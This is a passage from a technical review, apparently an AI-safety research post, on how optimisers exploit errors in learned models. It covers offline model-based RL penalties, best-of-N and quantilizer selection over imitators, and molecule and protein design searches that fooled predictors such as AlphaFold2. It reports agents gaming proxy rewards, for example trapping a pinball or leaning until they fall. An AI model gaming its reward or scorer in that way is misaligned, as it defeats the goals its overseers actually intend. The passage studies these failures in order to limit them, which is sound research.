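Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method has a guarantee if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough that λu covers the return lost to that error. Let E be the total u a policy accumulates in the model.

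1. A policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most λE.
2. Its penalised return is its return in the model minus λE. This is never above its real return, and never more than 2λE below it.
3. The planner picks the policy with the highest penalised return. Its real return is therefore at least as high as any other policy's real return minus 2λE, where E is the other policy's total.

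The guarantee favours policies that stay where the model is accurate, but it still allows risks when the gain is large enough. In practice nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues trained several models that each predict a spread of outcomes, and used the widest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

They tested the method on 12 sets of records from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert. Adding the penalty to short rollouts raised the average score on 11 of the 12. The exception was a hopping robot with many expert demonstrations, where the method scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without it, while plain imitation (behaviour cloning) scored 112.

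Later tests raised doubts about whether the penalty detects the model errors that policies exploit. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies without a penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed these policies' steps in the real environment and compared the model's true errors with MOPO's penalty. For a simulated running robot, the rank correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.78 on ordinary data from other policies. For the hopping robot, the correlation did not drop (0.73 compared with 0.71). They also found that much longer rollouts usually improved performance if the penalty was larger too.

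*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which should have been ideal, but the methods failed completely in most environments. With a perfect model the uncertainty penalty is zero, but because rollouts stop after a few steps, the agent still has to estimate the reward that would follow the last state. Some states appear only at the end of rollouts, so training never corrects their estimates, and the agent steers towards states whose estimates are too high. Model error couldn't explain how high these estimates went, because rewards in the model would have had to reach about 100 million and they stayed below 10.

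Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly been suppressing this second problem by accident. This problem can't explain the Doom result, because Ha and Schmidhuber's agent played whole games inside the model and needed no such estimates. But their finding does show that an optimiser can still exploit one learned component after another has been fixed.

### Searching for the model's errors

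Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, look for a simulator's weak points on purpose. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat. To find such steps, they define a new decision problem that has the real world's dynamics, but whose reward at each step is the distance between the simulator's prediction and what really happens. They prove that, for every policy,

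|real return − simulated return| ≤ d × L × (the highest total error that any policy can collect)

where L measures how sharply predicted returns can change from one state to a nearby one. An agent trained to seek out errors therefore gives an upper limit on how badly any policy could exploit the simulator.

Dann and colleagues call this a duality, but the theorem is only an upper bound, so the policy that collects the most error need not be the one that exploits the simulator most. In their example, a television shows static in the background, and a simulator that leaves out the static is wrong at every step but predicts every return correctly.

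Searching for errors helped in practice. Dann and colleagues first trained simulators of five systems on data that under-represented difficult events, such as a foot striking the ground. Collecting more data where errors were large cut the error for those events by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. In another test, they trained policies entirely inside simulators, then ran them in the real environment. The policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks when the simulators were trained with the error-seeking method, but failed on three when the simulators were trained in the standard way on data from a reward-seeking agent.

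All these experiments used simulated robots, simple control tasks or one scene from a game. A larger world model trained on more varied data would probably have fewer gaps, but a planner would also have many more situations to search. These results therefore don't show how exploitable such a model would be.

### How far the comparison holds

The two problems match up part by part:

| Planning in a learned world | Selecting from a learned imitator |
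|---|---|
| The dynamics model predicts what happens next | The imitator predicts what the human would do |
| The planner looks for the highest predicted return | The quantilizer keeps the top fraction q by proxy utility |
| Longer rollouts | Stricter selection |
| The model predicts too good an outcome | The imitator overstates a harmful action that scores highly |

The world model and the imitator both learn from a limited record of behaviour and are least reliable where that record is thin. Rollout length is only loosely analogous to selection strength. With ten possible actions per step, there are a thousand three-step sequences and a million six-step ones, so longer rollouts give the planner more options, much as a larger N does. But they also make the world model's predictions worse, whereas a smaller q doesn't change the imitator.

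Another difference is that an imitator supplies the options, while a dynamics model helps to score them. Errors in the dynamics model therefore lead to the winner's curse.

A single rare error in a dynamics model can also make a planner fail. Suppose the policy that collected the data would follow some sequence of actions one time in a billion, and the model wrongly predicts an enormous reward for it. A thorough planner will choose that sequence every time. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise its probability by at most a factor of 100, to one in ten million. A quantilizer is therefore unlikely to pick an error unless the imitator proposes it fairly often.

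However, errors in a dynamics model are easier to discover, because the agent can test any prediction by taking the action and observing the result. In Doom, the model predicted that the agent would survive for 2,086 steps, but the agent died after 193. Kurutach et al. and Janner et al. both trained their models on such outcomes, so the models learned from the failures of the plans that exploited them.

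Carrying out a plan doesn't show how often the adviser would have written it. To check the imitator's probability for the five new shops, the owner would have to ask the adviser for new plans and count how many include them. In 300 plans, the five shops would come up about three times if their true probability is 1%, and about nine times if it is the imitator's 3%. Quantilizing an imitator is therefore more like learning from old records alone, because in both cases the system gets no correction while it is optimising.

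### Quantilizing inside a learned model

A quantilizer can combine the two approaches by choosing among plans that a dynamics model has scored. The 1/q bound then limits model exploitation, because it applies to the average amount by which the model overestimates a plan's return, counting underestimates as zero. If that average is 1 for the demonstrator's own plans, it is at most 10 for the plans a 0.1-quantilizer chooses, but it has no such limit for those of an unrestricted planner.

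Carey credits Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch with independently rediscovering quantilization for planning in a learned model in their 2017 paper, *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*. They trained a dynamics model on a simulated two-jointed arm making smooth random movements. When they searched freely for actions that would push an object to a target, the search found jerky movements unlike anything in the training data. With simpler dynamics models, it also found plans in which the object moved without being touched or the arm passed through it.

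One remedy was a second model, trained to generate action sequences like those in the data. It turns a code of eight numbers into ten steps of movement, and the planner searches over codes instead of actions. The resulting movements were smooth, and the rewards in the environment closely matched the predicted rewards.

Mishra and colleagues' method resembles quantilization less closely than Carey's remark suggests. It searches for the best code, whereas a quantilizer would draw at random from the top fraction. Nothing in the objective keeps the planner away from very unlikely codes, so the planner can pick a sequence that the second model would almost never generate, and the 1/q cap doesn't apply.

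The second model is also a learned imitator, but of random movements instead of a person. It learned from the same recordings as the dynamics model, so if it generates a movement that the recordings don't contain, the dynamics model has no data on that movement either and may score it far too highly. A true quantilizer that sampled from an imitator would face this problem too.

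## What happens when robots choose the best of a cloned policy's suggestions?

Robots already choose actions in roughly this way. The method comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records without trying actions itself. It learns a *Q-function*, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action in a given state. An action's value is the reward it brought plus the value of the best action available next. If the records don't contain that next action, its value is a guess, and choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value is overestimated, which is the winner's curse.

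In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same records of a simulated hopping robot. One agent's actions produced the records. The other only learned from them, and it did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps recorded from an expert soon learned to take actions the expert wouldn't, because it overvalued them.

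One remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains an imitator on the recorded actions and considers only actions close to the imitator's proposals. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly towards a higher value, and the robot takes the one with the highest value. The recorded actions in such datasets usually come from another program rather than a person, so the equivalent of a non-human action is one that this program would never take.

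### Best-of-N at every step

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the adjusting network, which leaves plain best-of-N with the Q-function as the scorer. The same rule sets the values that the Q-function learns from. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, its target value is

r + d × the average of max[Q(s′, a₁), …, Q(s′, a_N)]

where a₁ to a_N are fresh draws from the imitator and d discounts later rewards. With N = 1, this gives the value of simply following the imitator. As N grows, it approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions the imitator might take.

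Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that increasing N, the number of actions sampled from the imitator, never makes the policy worse if the values are exact. But they warned that a very large N makes the robot more likely to draw an action that is outside the data and has a wrong value. A smaller N therefore helps guard against the imitator's mistakes.

The risk builds up because the robot selects at every step. Suppose one in 100,000 of the imitator's actions is an error that always gets the highest score. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that only imitates would have about a 1% chance of making at least one such error. Taking the best of 32 candidates at each step would raise that chance to about 27%.

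Ghasemipour and colleagues tried seven values of N, from 5 to 400, on simulated walking, running and hopping robots. Performance rose with N on some datasets, as the theory predicts, but was erratic on others. On datasets that mixed records from a half-trained robot and an expert, small values of N worked well and performance tended to fall as N grew.

Their follow-up checks suggest that much of that fall had causes other than the predicted damage. For the running robot, a large N slowed training, and performance was still improving when training ended. For the hopping robot, larger training batches mostly fixed the problem. The walking robot's performance rose and then collapsed during training, but it did the same under BCQ, which selects actions differently.

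Five candidates were often enough. When the data came from a running robot that moved at random, choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from 0 to about 2,000. Random behaviour covers nearly every action, so its imitator can suggest almost none that are missing from the data. In a small maze, plain imitation scored 59, while choosing the best of 100 candidates scored 91. On two of three kitchen tasks with a robot arm, choosing from only 8 candidates worked best.

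The type of imitator mattered more clearly than N did. Ghasemipour and colleagues' main imitator chooses an action one component at a time, taking the earlier components into account. They replaced it with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that turns a short random code into an action, which earlier work had used. The two imitators performed almost identically on their own, but with selection the autoencoder did much worse, and its results never rose steadily with N.

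Following earlier work, Ghasemipour and colleagues restricted the autoencoder's random codes to a narrow range, which makes its proposals less varied. It may therefore have left out good actions, so this result doesn't show that it proposed bad actions that scored highly.

### Changing only the imitator

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares three imitators, each with 32 candidate actions. The main one is a *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. The others are a Gaussian model, which fits a single bell curve to the actions in each state, and a variational autoencoder. The table shows scores for a simulated four-legged robot that must find its way through a maze after learning from records of undirected wandering.

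| Maze and dataset | Diffusion | Gaussian | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, default | 92.0 | 93.3 | 91.6 |
| Small, diverse | 85.3 | 88.3 | 78.3 |
| Medium, play | 81.3 | 80.0 | 68.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 82.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| Large, play | 59.3 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Large, diverse | 45.5 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Average | 74.2 | 69.4 | 59.7 |

The diffusion model did better on average, but the Gaussian scored highest on three of the six tasks and almost matched it on a fourth. The diffusion model's overall lead over the Gaussian comes entirely from the large mazes. Each figure averages only three or four training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

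Results were similarly mixed on nine tasks with walking, running and hopping robots. The diffusion model had the highest average, 75.6, against 70.9 for the autoencoder and 67.9 for the Gaussian. But when all the records came from one half-trained robot, it averaged 60.3, below the Gaussian's 60.8 and the autoencoder's 62.7, and both beat it on the hopping and walking robots. Its advantage was largest on records from both a half-trained robot and an expert, where it averaged 103.7, against 95.5 for the autoencoder and 86.2 for the Gaussian.

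A single bell curve can't represent two different ways of behaving. Chen, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can win by driving at full throttle to the left or to the right. A bell curve fitted to both puts much of its probability in between, on actions that barely move the car. These actions are imitation errors that waste candidates, but an accurate scorer would reject them because they have low value.

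The comparison also changes the Q-function, because the method estimates future values by scoring 16 actions drawn from the imitator. Chen, Lu and colleagues did train one version whose Q-function learned only from the rewards in the records, so its imitator affected the candidates but not their scores. They tested this version only with the diffusion model, and it averaged 72.3 on the walking, running and hopping tasks and 43.3 in the mazes. Testing the other imitators this way would have been a cleaner comparison.

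Selection can also fail because the imitator rarely proposes anything good. In *PLAS*, Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) had a real robot slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. Most of their data came from an earlier robot's training, and only about 300 steps came from an expert. Plain imitation failed, and BCQ did little better. Zhou and colleagues suspect BCQ stuck too closely to the mostly poor data. Their method searches over the autoencoder's codes instead of sampling them, and it finished close to the expert's level.

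### Ranking actions while the robot runs

In *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023), the Q-function learns only from recorded actions, so the imitator's errors can't distort the Q-function's values during training. But when the robot acts, a diffusion imitator supplies the candidate actions, and the Q-function may have to score one that is unlike any in its training data.

In their theory, the policy chooses randomly among the candidates, favoring better ones. In one version, actions above a threshold get a weight of τ and those below it get 1 − τ. With τ = 0.9, a high-scoring candidate is nine times as likely to be chosen as a low-scoring one, which makes the rule a softened quantilizer. In practice, they found that taking the highest-scoring candidate usually worked better, which is not surprising on tasks with no hidden harms.

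Researchers now apply best-of-N to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *DiVeR* (2026), a pretrained policy proposes N short sequences of movements and a learned scorer picks one, which is nearly the same setup as best-of-N for language models.

How selection affects imitation errors depends on what the score rewards. *RoboMonkey* (2025) trains its scorer to prefer candidates closer to the recorded movement. Selecting by this score should remove imitation errors, at least in situations like those in the data. However, RoboMonkey also fits a bell curve to its first samples and draws further candidates from the curve. If the policy sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, some of these candidates could go straight into it.

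*Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) ranks candidates by the policy's confidence. This ranking would probably reject rare errors, but not ones the policy makes confidently. *VeriSpace* (2026) scores a movement by whether it fits the geometry of the scene and brings the task closer to completion. This score is the closest to a proxy utility, since an unusual movement can score well if it seems to make progress.

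A scorer can also learn from the outcomes of the policy's own earlier attempts. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks new candidates this way, and notes that extra samples help only if the system can tell which one is best. The earlier attempts give the scorer evidence about how some of the policy's errors turned out, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

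*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) uses outcomes in a similar way during training. For each recorded state, the method compares the policy's own action with a recorded one, often a human correction, and trains the policy to imitate whichever has the higher value. On a real robot that picks up a USB plug and inserts it, the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while an established method took about five hours to reach 100%. The selection is very mild, since there are only two candidates, and new trials keep correcting the values. Wang and Wang have not yet reported tests that separate the effect of the selection rule from that of their other changes.

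### Selecting before imitating

Another option is to rank the demonstrations first and train an imitator only on the top fraction. The score then applies only to actions the demonstrator took. The new imitator will still make errors, but no later step selects the ones that score well.

Carey built quantilizers this way from human demonstrations on three tasks where the proxy score differed from the true goal.

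| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Agents trained to maximise the proxy score exploited it on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. On every task, the quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than these agents.

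Plain imitation was harder to beat. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed it on Hopper, where people who leaned further forward also tended to do better at the true goal. Larger values of q made little difference there. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where Carey's theory gave quantilizers a guarantee.

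A shortage of data may explain part of this. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. Imitation also added its own errors. In Hopper, people could push each joint only forwards, backwards or not at all. But the trained controller used the average of its predictions, which could be a partial push that nobody had made.

Carey's method has an advantage over selecting at every step because it ranks whole episodes. With perfect imitation and plenty of demonstrations, a 0.1-quantilizer makes any complete sequence of actions at most ten times as likely as it is under the demonstrator's policy, and this limit doesn't multiply with each step.

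### Filtering single actions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues filter individual actions instead. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, use these steps:

1. Train an imitator and a Q-function on all the records.
2. In each recorded state, draw 100 actions from the imitator and score them.
3. Set a cutoff at, say, the 90th percentile of those scores.
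4. Keep the recorded action if it scores above the cutoff, and train a new policy on the actions kept.

With perfect estimates, the new policy would be a 0.1-quantilizer of the demonstrator in every state. The method scores the first imitator's invented actions only to set the cutoff, and the new policy never imitates them. If they score too highly, the cutoff rises and the method discards good data. For example, if 5% of the imitator's actions are errors that outscore everything else, only about 5% of recorded actions will pass a cutoff meant to keep 10%, and none will pass if such errors make up 10%.

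The table compares this method with plain imitation and with imitating only the episodes that earned the most reward. Each number is an average across three simulated robots, and the researchers tuned the filters separately for each task.

| Source of the records | Plain imitation | Best episodes only | Best actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained robot | 53.5 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| That robot's earlier training | 27.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
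| Half-trained robot and expert | 62.9 | 103.6 | 104.9 |
| Random movement | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

Filtering by action beat plain imitation on all 12 tasks. Filtering whole episodes achieved most of that gain, but it failed in the medium and large mazes, where a robot has to combine useful parts of different journeys, and never scored above 1 there. Filtering by action also scored poorly at first, but it averaged 50 across the six mazes after Brandfonbrener and colleagues alternated repeatedly between estimating values and improving the policy. Chen, Lu and colleagues' diffusion imitator, which selects after imitating, averaged 74.

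Filtering demonstrations before imitating them does the most harm when there are few to begin with. If imitation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the imitation-error term in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' performance bound grows as (1/q)^1.5, where q is the fraction of data kept. Keeping 1% of the data instead of 10% makes that term about 32 times as large. The bound is probably pessimistic, but their experiment on a simple artificial problem showed the same trade-off. Stricter filters left better actions to imitate but made the results more variable, and the best cutoff depended on the amount of data.

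Filtering the demonstrations can produce as many errors as it avoids. In the earlier example, selecting the top tenth of an imitator's actions turned an error mass of 1% into a 10% share of errors. If we instead train only on the top tenth of the demonstrations, the error mass also rises to 10% if it is inversely proportional to the amount of data, or to 3.2% if it is inversely proportional to the square root of that amount. These errors aren't selected for their high scores, however. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' policy may avoid some of this increase because they start with the imitator trained on all the data, then train it further on the actions that pass the filter.

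### Value errors or imitation errors?

In these offline tests, selection goes wrong only if the imitator proposes an action outside the data and the Q-function overvalues it. There is good evidence that the Q-function overvalues such actions. Zhou and colleagues let their robots adjust the imitator's proposals by up to a set amount, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. When they trained on records of a half-trained hopping robot, the score was 32.9 with no adjustment, 35.5 with adjustments of up to 0.05, and only 2.5 with adjustments of up to 0.2. On records of random hopping, which cover many more actions, larger adjustments slightly improved the score.

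It is less clear how often imitators propose such actions by themselves. The autoencoder's poor results with selection suggest that they may, but both Ghasemipour and colleagues and Chen, Lu and colleagues used the imitator both to supply candidates and to train the scorer. A bad imitator could therefore have hurt performance by proposing errors, leaving out good actions, or distorting the values, and we can't separate these effects using only the final scores.

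The offline tests of selection after imitation also have no harms that the reward leaves out, because the Q-function estimates the same reward that the researchers use to judge the robot. These tests can therefore show damage only from actions that the Q-function overvalues. Carey's tasks do include harms that the reward leaves out, but Carey selected before imitating.

Simulated robots would make it fairly easy to separate the two errors. Researchers can reset the simulator to the same state, try each of the 32 candidates, and compare each one's actual return with its Q-value. When the demonstrator is a program that samples actions from a known distribution, they can also calculate the selected action's exact overstatement ratio, which is impossible with a human demonstrator.

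## What has protein and molecule design shown about searching a learned generative model?

Chemists and biologists have a check that the robot tests lacked. They can make a design and measure it in a laboratory, without relying on the score that selected it. Before that stage, they often work in the same way as offline reinforcement learning: they take a fixed set of measured designs and look for a new one that would measure better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review this field and describe two learned parts. A generative model learns p(x), how likely a design x is to appear among known ones. A predictor learns p(y|x), the chance that design x has the desired property y. Bayes' rule combines them:

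p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

The generative model corresponds to the imitator, except that it imitates evolved proteins or catalogued molecules instead of a person. The predictor supplies the proxy utility. The simplest search, *post hoc filtering*, draws many designs from the generative model and keeps those with the best predictions, so it is equivalent to best-of-N or a quantilizer. The predictor can leave out properties that matter. For example, a protein predicted to glow brightly may never fold.

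The comparison is weaker in other respects. A protein that doesn't fold wastes a batch of bacteria, and the designers find out within days or weeks, whereas the bakery owner might never trace a harm back to her imitator. Designers also often want something that doesn't exist in nature, so an "error" by the generative model may be what they are looking for. The known examples are also evidence only of what is possible. Many toxins are natural, so a natural protein isn't safe in the way that a trusted adviser's plan is.

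### How a search drifts away from real molecules

Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, studied a well-known system that searches for drug-like molecules. It goes wrong as follows:

1. The system writes each molecule as a line of text. Methane, for instance, is the single letter C.
2. A variational autoencoder learns from 249,456 drug-like molecules to compress each one into a code of 56 numbers. Its decoder turns a code back into text, one character at a time.
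3. Another model learns to predict a molecule's score from its code.
4. The search picks codes with a high *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which a code's score might beat the best so far, counting shortfalls as zero. Because shortfalls don't count, uncertainty makes a code more attractive, and the search moves towards codes unlike any in the data.
5. The decoder has never learned what to do with such codes, so it produces broken text or a trivial molecule.

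To test this explanation, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato took sets of 50 codes and decoded each code 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as they added more noise to codes from the training data, and it was lowest for the codes the search had chosen. The decoder also produced methane much too often from codes far from the training data. They suspect this is because C is the most common character, so the decoder is likely to write a single "C", which is methane, and stop when the code gives it little information.

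They then trained a classifier to recognise codes that decode properly and restricted the search to those. The share of chosen codes that gave drug-like molecules rose from under 5% to over 80%, though "drug-like" here means only that the text was valid and longer than about five characters. The number of distinct new molecules rose much less. The average new molecule also scored better on a standard measure of drug-likeness, rising from the 11th percentile of the training data to the 79th.

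The decoder often made errors in the places the search went, but there is no sign that those errors scored well. They mostly wasted attempts. The search went there because it favored uncertainty and didn't account for how rarely the autoencoder would use such codes. Mishra and colleagues' planner didn't account for rarity either, and the 1/q cap applies to neither method.

One of the scores was also faulty. It rises without limit as molecules dissolve more readily in oil than in water, although chemists want a moderate value. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato acknowledge this and kept the score so that others could compare results. The restricted search reached the 92nd percentile on it, up from the 36th, so fixing the generative model's errors made the system better at maximizing a score that doesn't match what chemists want.

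### Is the generator or the predictor at fault?

In 2019, Renz and colleagues tested whether molecule generators exploit their predictors. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto reproduced the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), but disputed what it meant.

Renz and colleagues took three public datasets of molecules tested for activity against a biological target. The datasets had 842, 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40, 140 and 59 were active. They split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers of the same type:

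- the *optimization* classifier, trained on the first half, whose score the generators tried to maximise;
- the *model control*, trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- the *data control*, trained on the other half.

If a molecule is really active, its optimization score and two control scores should tend to agree. Renz and colleagues found that three different generators raised the optimization score, but the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. They concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the classifier behind the optimization score and of the half of the data it was trained on. The generated molecules also resembled that half more than the other, and many were unstable, impossible to synthesise, or built from very unusual fragments.

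Langevin and colleagues found the same gap in real molecules. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training, added close chemical relatives to get enough high-scoring molecules, and scored them all with the three classifiers. On one dataset, the real molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. The researchers used these results to predict the control scores during generation, and the generators did no worse than predicted. They also built new tasks on which the classifiers agreed about real molecules, and the failure didn't appear on those tasks.

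This is close to the test suggested earlier for separating proxy error from imitator error, and the result suggests that the error is in the predictor. With 40 active molecules to learn from, a classifier's top scores are prone to the winner's curse. But Langevin and colleagues add that the generators may still exploit quirks. Real molecules with very high scores are scarce, so the comparison is least reliable for the high-scoring molecules that a generator ends up producing. The control classifiers also predict only activity, so they could agree on a molecule that nobody can make.

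The drug-design company Iktos writes in *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) that generated molecules are often inactive once synthesized, mostly because the search has over-optimized the predicted scores.

### Using the generative model as a restraint

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, keep the search close to known designs by building the generative model into its goal. Let S be the event that a design meets the target, such as a protein being brighter than some threshold. They want to sample from

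p(x|S) = P(S|x) p(x) / P(S)

The predictor supplies P(S|x), which is at most 1, so no design becomes more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it is under the generative model. A quantilizer with q = P(S) has the same cap. If the predictor is always certain, so that P(S|x) is either 0 or 1, the formula describes a quantilizer exactly.

Interesting targets are very rare, so sampling from the generative model and waiting for a success would take too long. The method approaches the target in rounds:

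1. Draw designs from a search model, which starts as a copy of the generative model.
2. Set a threshold among their predicted values, never lower than in the last round.
3. Weight each design by its chance of passing the threshold, multiplied by the generative model's probability for it and divided by the search model's.
4. Refit the search model to the weighted designs, and repeat.

The ratio in step 3 restrains the search. If the search model now produces a protein ten times as often as the generative model would, that protein's weight is divided by ten.

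Brookes and colleagues tested the method on simulated protein fluorescence. They trained the predictors and the generative model on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of a real dataset, so any good design had to go beyond the data. Three of the seven rival methods didn't use a generative model, and all three found proteins with high predicted but low true fluorescence. One of the three came from *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. They had argued there that a fixed generative model might restrict the search unnecessarily, and suggested that their method did better because it left the model out.

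The restraint is only as good as the generative model. Brookes and colleagues assume that the model can approximate the data well. They mention that other researchers had found pathologies in some generative models, but report seeing none in their own setting. The assumption is much harder to meet when the target is rare. Suppose one in a million of the model's proteins meets the target. If one in ten million is an error that meets the target, errors will make up 10% of the final designs. Ordinary tests of the generative model would not detect errors that rare.

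The search model is also a learned copy, fitted by maximum likelihood in step 4. As in behaviour cloning, maximum likelihood penalises the model only lightly for giving probability to designs that were not in its training data. The ratio in step 3 corrects for these designs in the next round by comparing them with the original generative model, but nothing in the procedure corrects the original model's own mistakes.

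Brookes and colleagues use the generative model mainly to identify where the predictor had training data and can therefore be trusted, so they train both models on the same proteins. Both models can then fail on the same inputs, as in Mishra and colleagues' planner.

### Retraining the predictor during the search

In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) instead adapt the predictor, which the field calls an "oracle", as the search moves to new designs. They define the *oracle gap* as the average difference between the predicted and true chance of meeting the target, taken over the designs the search is currently producing. If the gap is small, the search's apparent success is close to its real success.

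No new measurements are available, so they retrain the predictor on the old data with new weights. Each known design x counts in proportion to

w(x) = (search model's probability of x) / (training distribution's probability of x)

Data near the current search then get more weight, but a few points may end up with nearly all of it, which leaves the predictor little to learn from. Fannjiang and Listgarten reduced this problem by raising the weights to the power 0.2.

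They tried this with six search methods on a simulated search for materials that superconduct at high temperatures. From each method, they took the fifth of designs with the highest predicted temperatures and looked up the true temperatures. All figures are in kelvin and are averages over ten trials. The error is the root mean square difference between predicted and true temperatures.

| Search method | Median true temperature, fixed predictor | Median true temperature, retrained predictor | Error, fixed predictor | Error, retrained predictor |
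|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback method | 49.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 148.3 | 29.4 |
| CMA-ES (an evolutionary search) | 42.1 | 50.2 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

The last row shows how large a predictor's errors can become when the search is unrestrained. The typical error was about 27,000 kelvin. Conditioning on the generative model kept the error to 17 kelvin, but the median design was slightly worse than with the unrestrained version of the same method (51.5 against 57.0). With conditioning, the predictions were also almost useless for ranking designs, with a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and true temperatures until retraining raised it to 0.56. A restraint can evidently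 prevent absurd predictions without making the remaining ones useful for ranking designs.

Autofocusing needs a generative model too, because each known design's weight is calculated by dividing by the design's estimated probability. If the model understates that probability by a factor of ten, the design gets ten times the weight it should. Raising the weights to the power 0.2 reduces this error to a factor of 1.6, so it probably also protects against the generative model's errors. The experiment hardly tests this weakness, because Fannjiang and Listgarten drew their simulated training data from a multivariate bell curve fitted to the real materials. The training distribution therefore had a simple, known shape, unlike the distributions of real proteins and molecules.

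### Proteins that fooled a structure predictor

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest laboratory case in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*. They wanted to design new proteins whose copies fit together into rings, and they used AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. They started with a random string of amino acids, made random changes, and usually kept those that raised AlphaFold2's confidence in a symmetric structure. After a few hundred steps, its confidence was usually high.

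They chose 150 of these designs and put them into bacteria. Almost none produced a useful amount of soluble protein, and none of the few that did had both the right size and the right kind of structure.

The researchers then kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. They used ProteinMPNN, a generative model that proposes amino acid sequences for a given shape, to produce 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 to check whether the new sequences would assemble correctly.

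| | Optimized against AlphaFold2 | Rewritten by ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Produced well by bacteria | almost none | 71 |
| Median soluble yield (mg per litre of culture) | 9 | 247 |
| Size consistent with the design | none convincingly | 50 |

At least 21 of the 96 designs had the right number of copies in a more exact test, and the team's seven crystal structures closely matched the designs.

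The search exploited AlphaFold2, the scorer, because the first stage had no generative model to exploit. Wicky and colleagues suspect that the search had found *adversarial* sequences, whose structures AlphaFold2 predicts confidently even though the sequences have unrealistic physical properties. Results from an independent structure predictor support this. Its predictions were not confident for most of the original sequences, but they were for nearly all of the rewritten ones.

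The rescue looks a lot like best-of-N with a learned imitator. ProteinMPNN supplied a few dozen candidates, and the same scorer that had failed badly as the target of an open search worked well as a filter. Wicky and colleagues likewise say that dozens of evaluations are much less likely to overfit than hundreds. This result is encouraging for quantilizers, at least at mild selection strengths. But it doesn't test selection at N = 10,000, and it can't show whether the 25 rewritten designs that bacteria didn't produce well failed because of ProteinMPNN, AlphaFold2 or chance.

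This repair has since become routine in protein design. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) describes BindCraft, a popular program for designing proteins that bind a chosen target. BindCraft also optimizes sequences directly against AlphaFold. The resulting proteins get high confidence scores but are often hard to produce in the laboratory, so the program passes them to ProteinMPNN for refinement. *TorchCraft* (2026), which optimizes against the newer AlphaFold3 and has produced working binders, still lists evaluation on more than the optimized confidence scores as a requirement.

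### Repetition in protein language models

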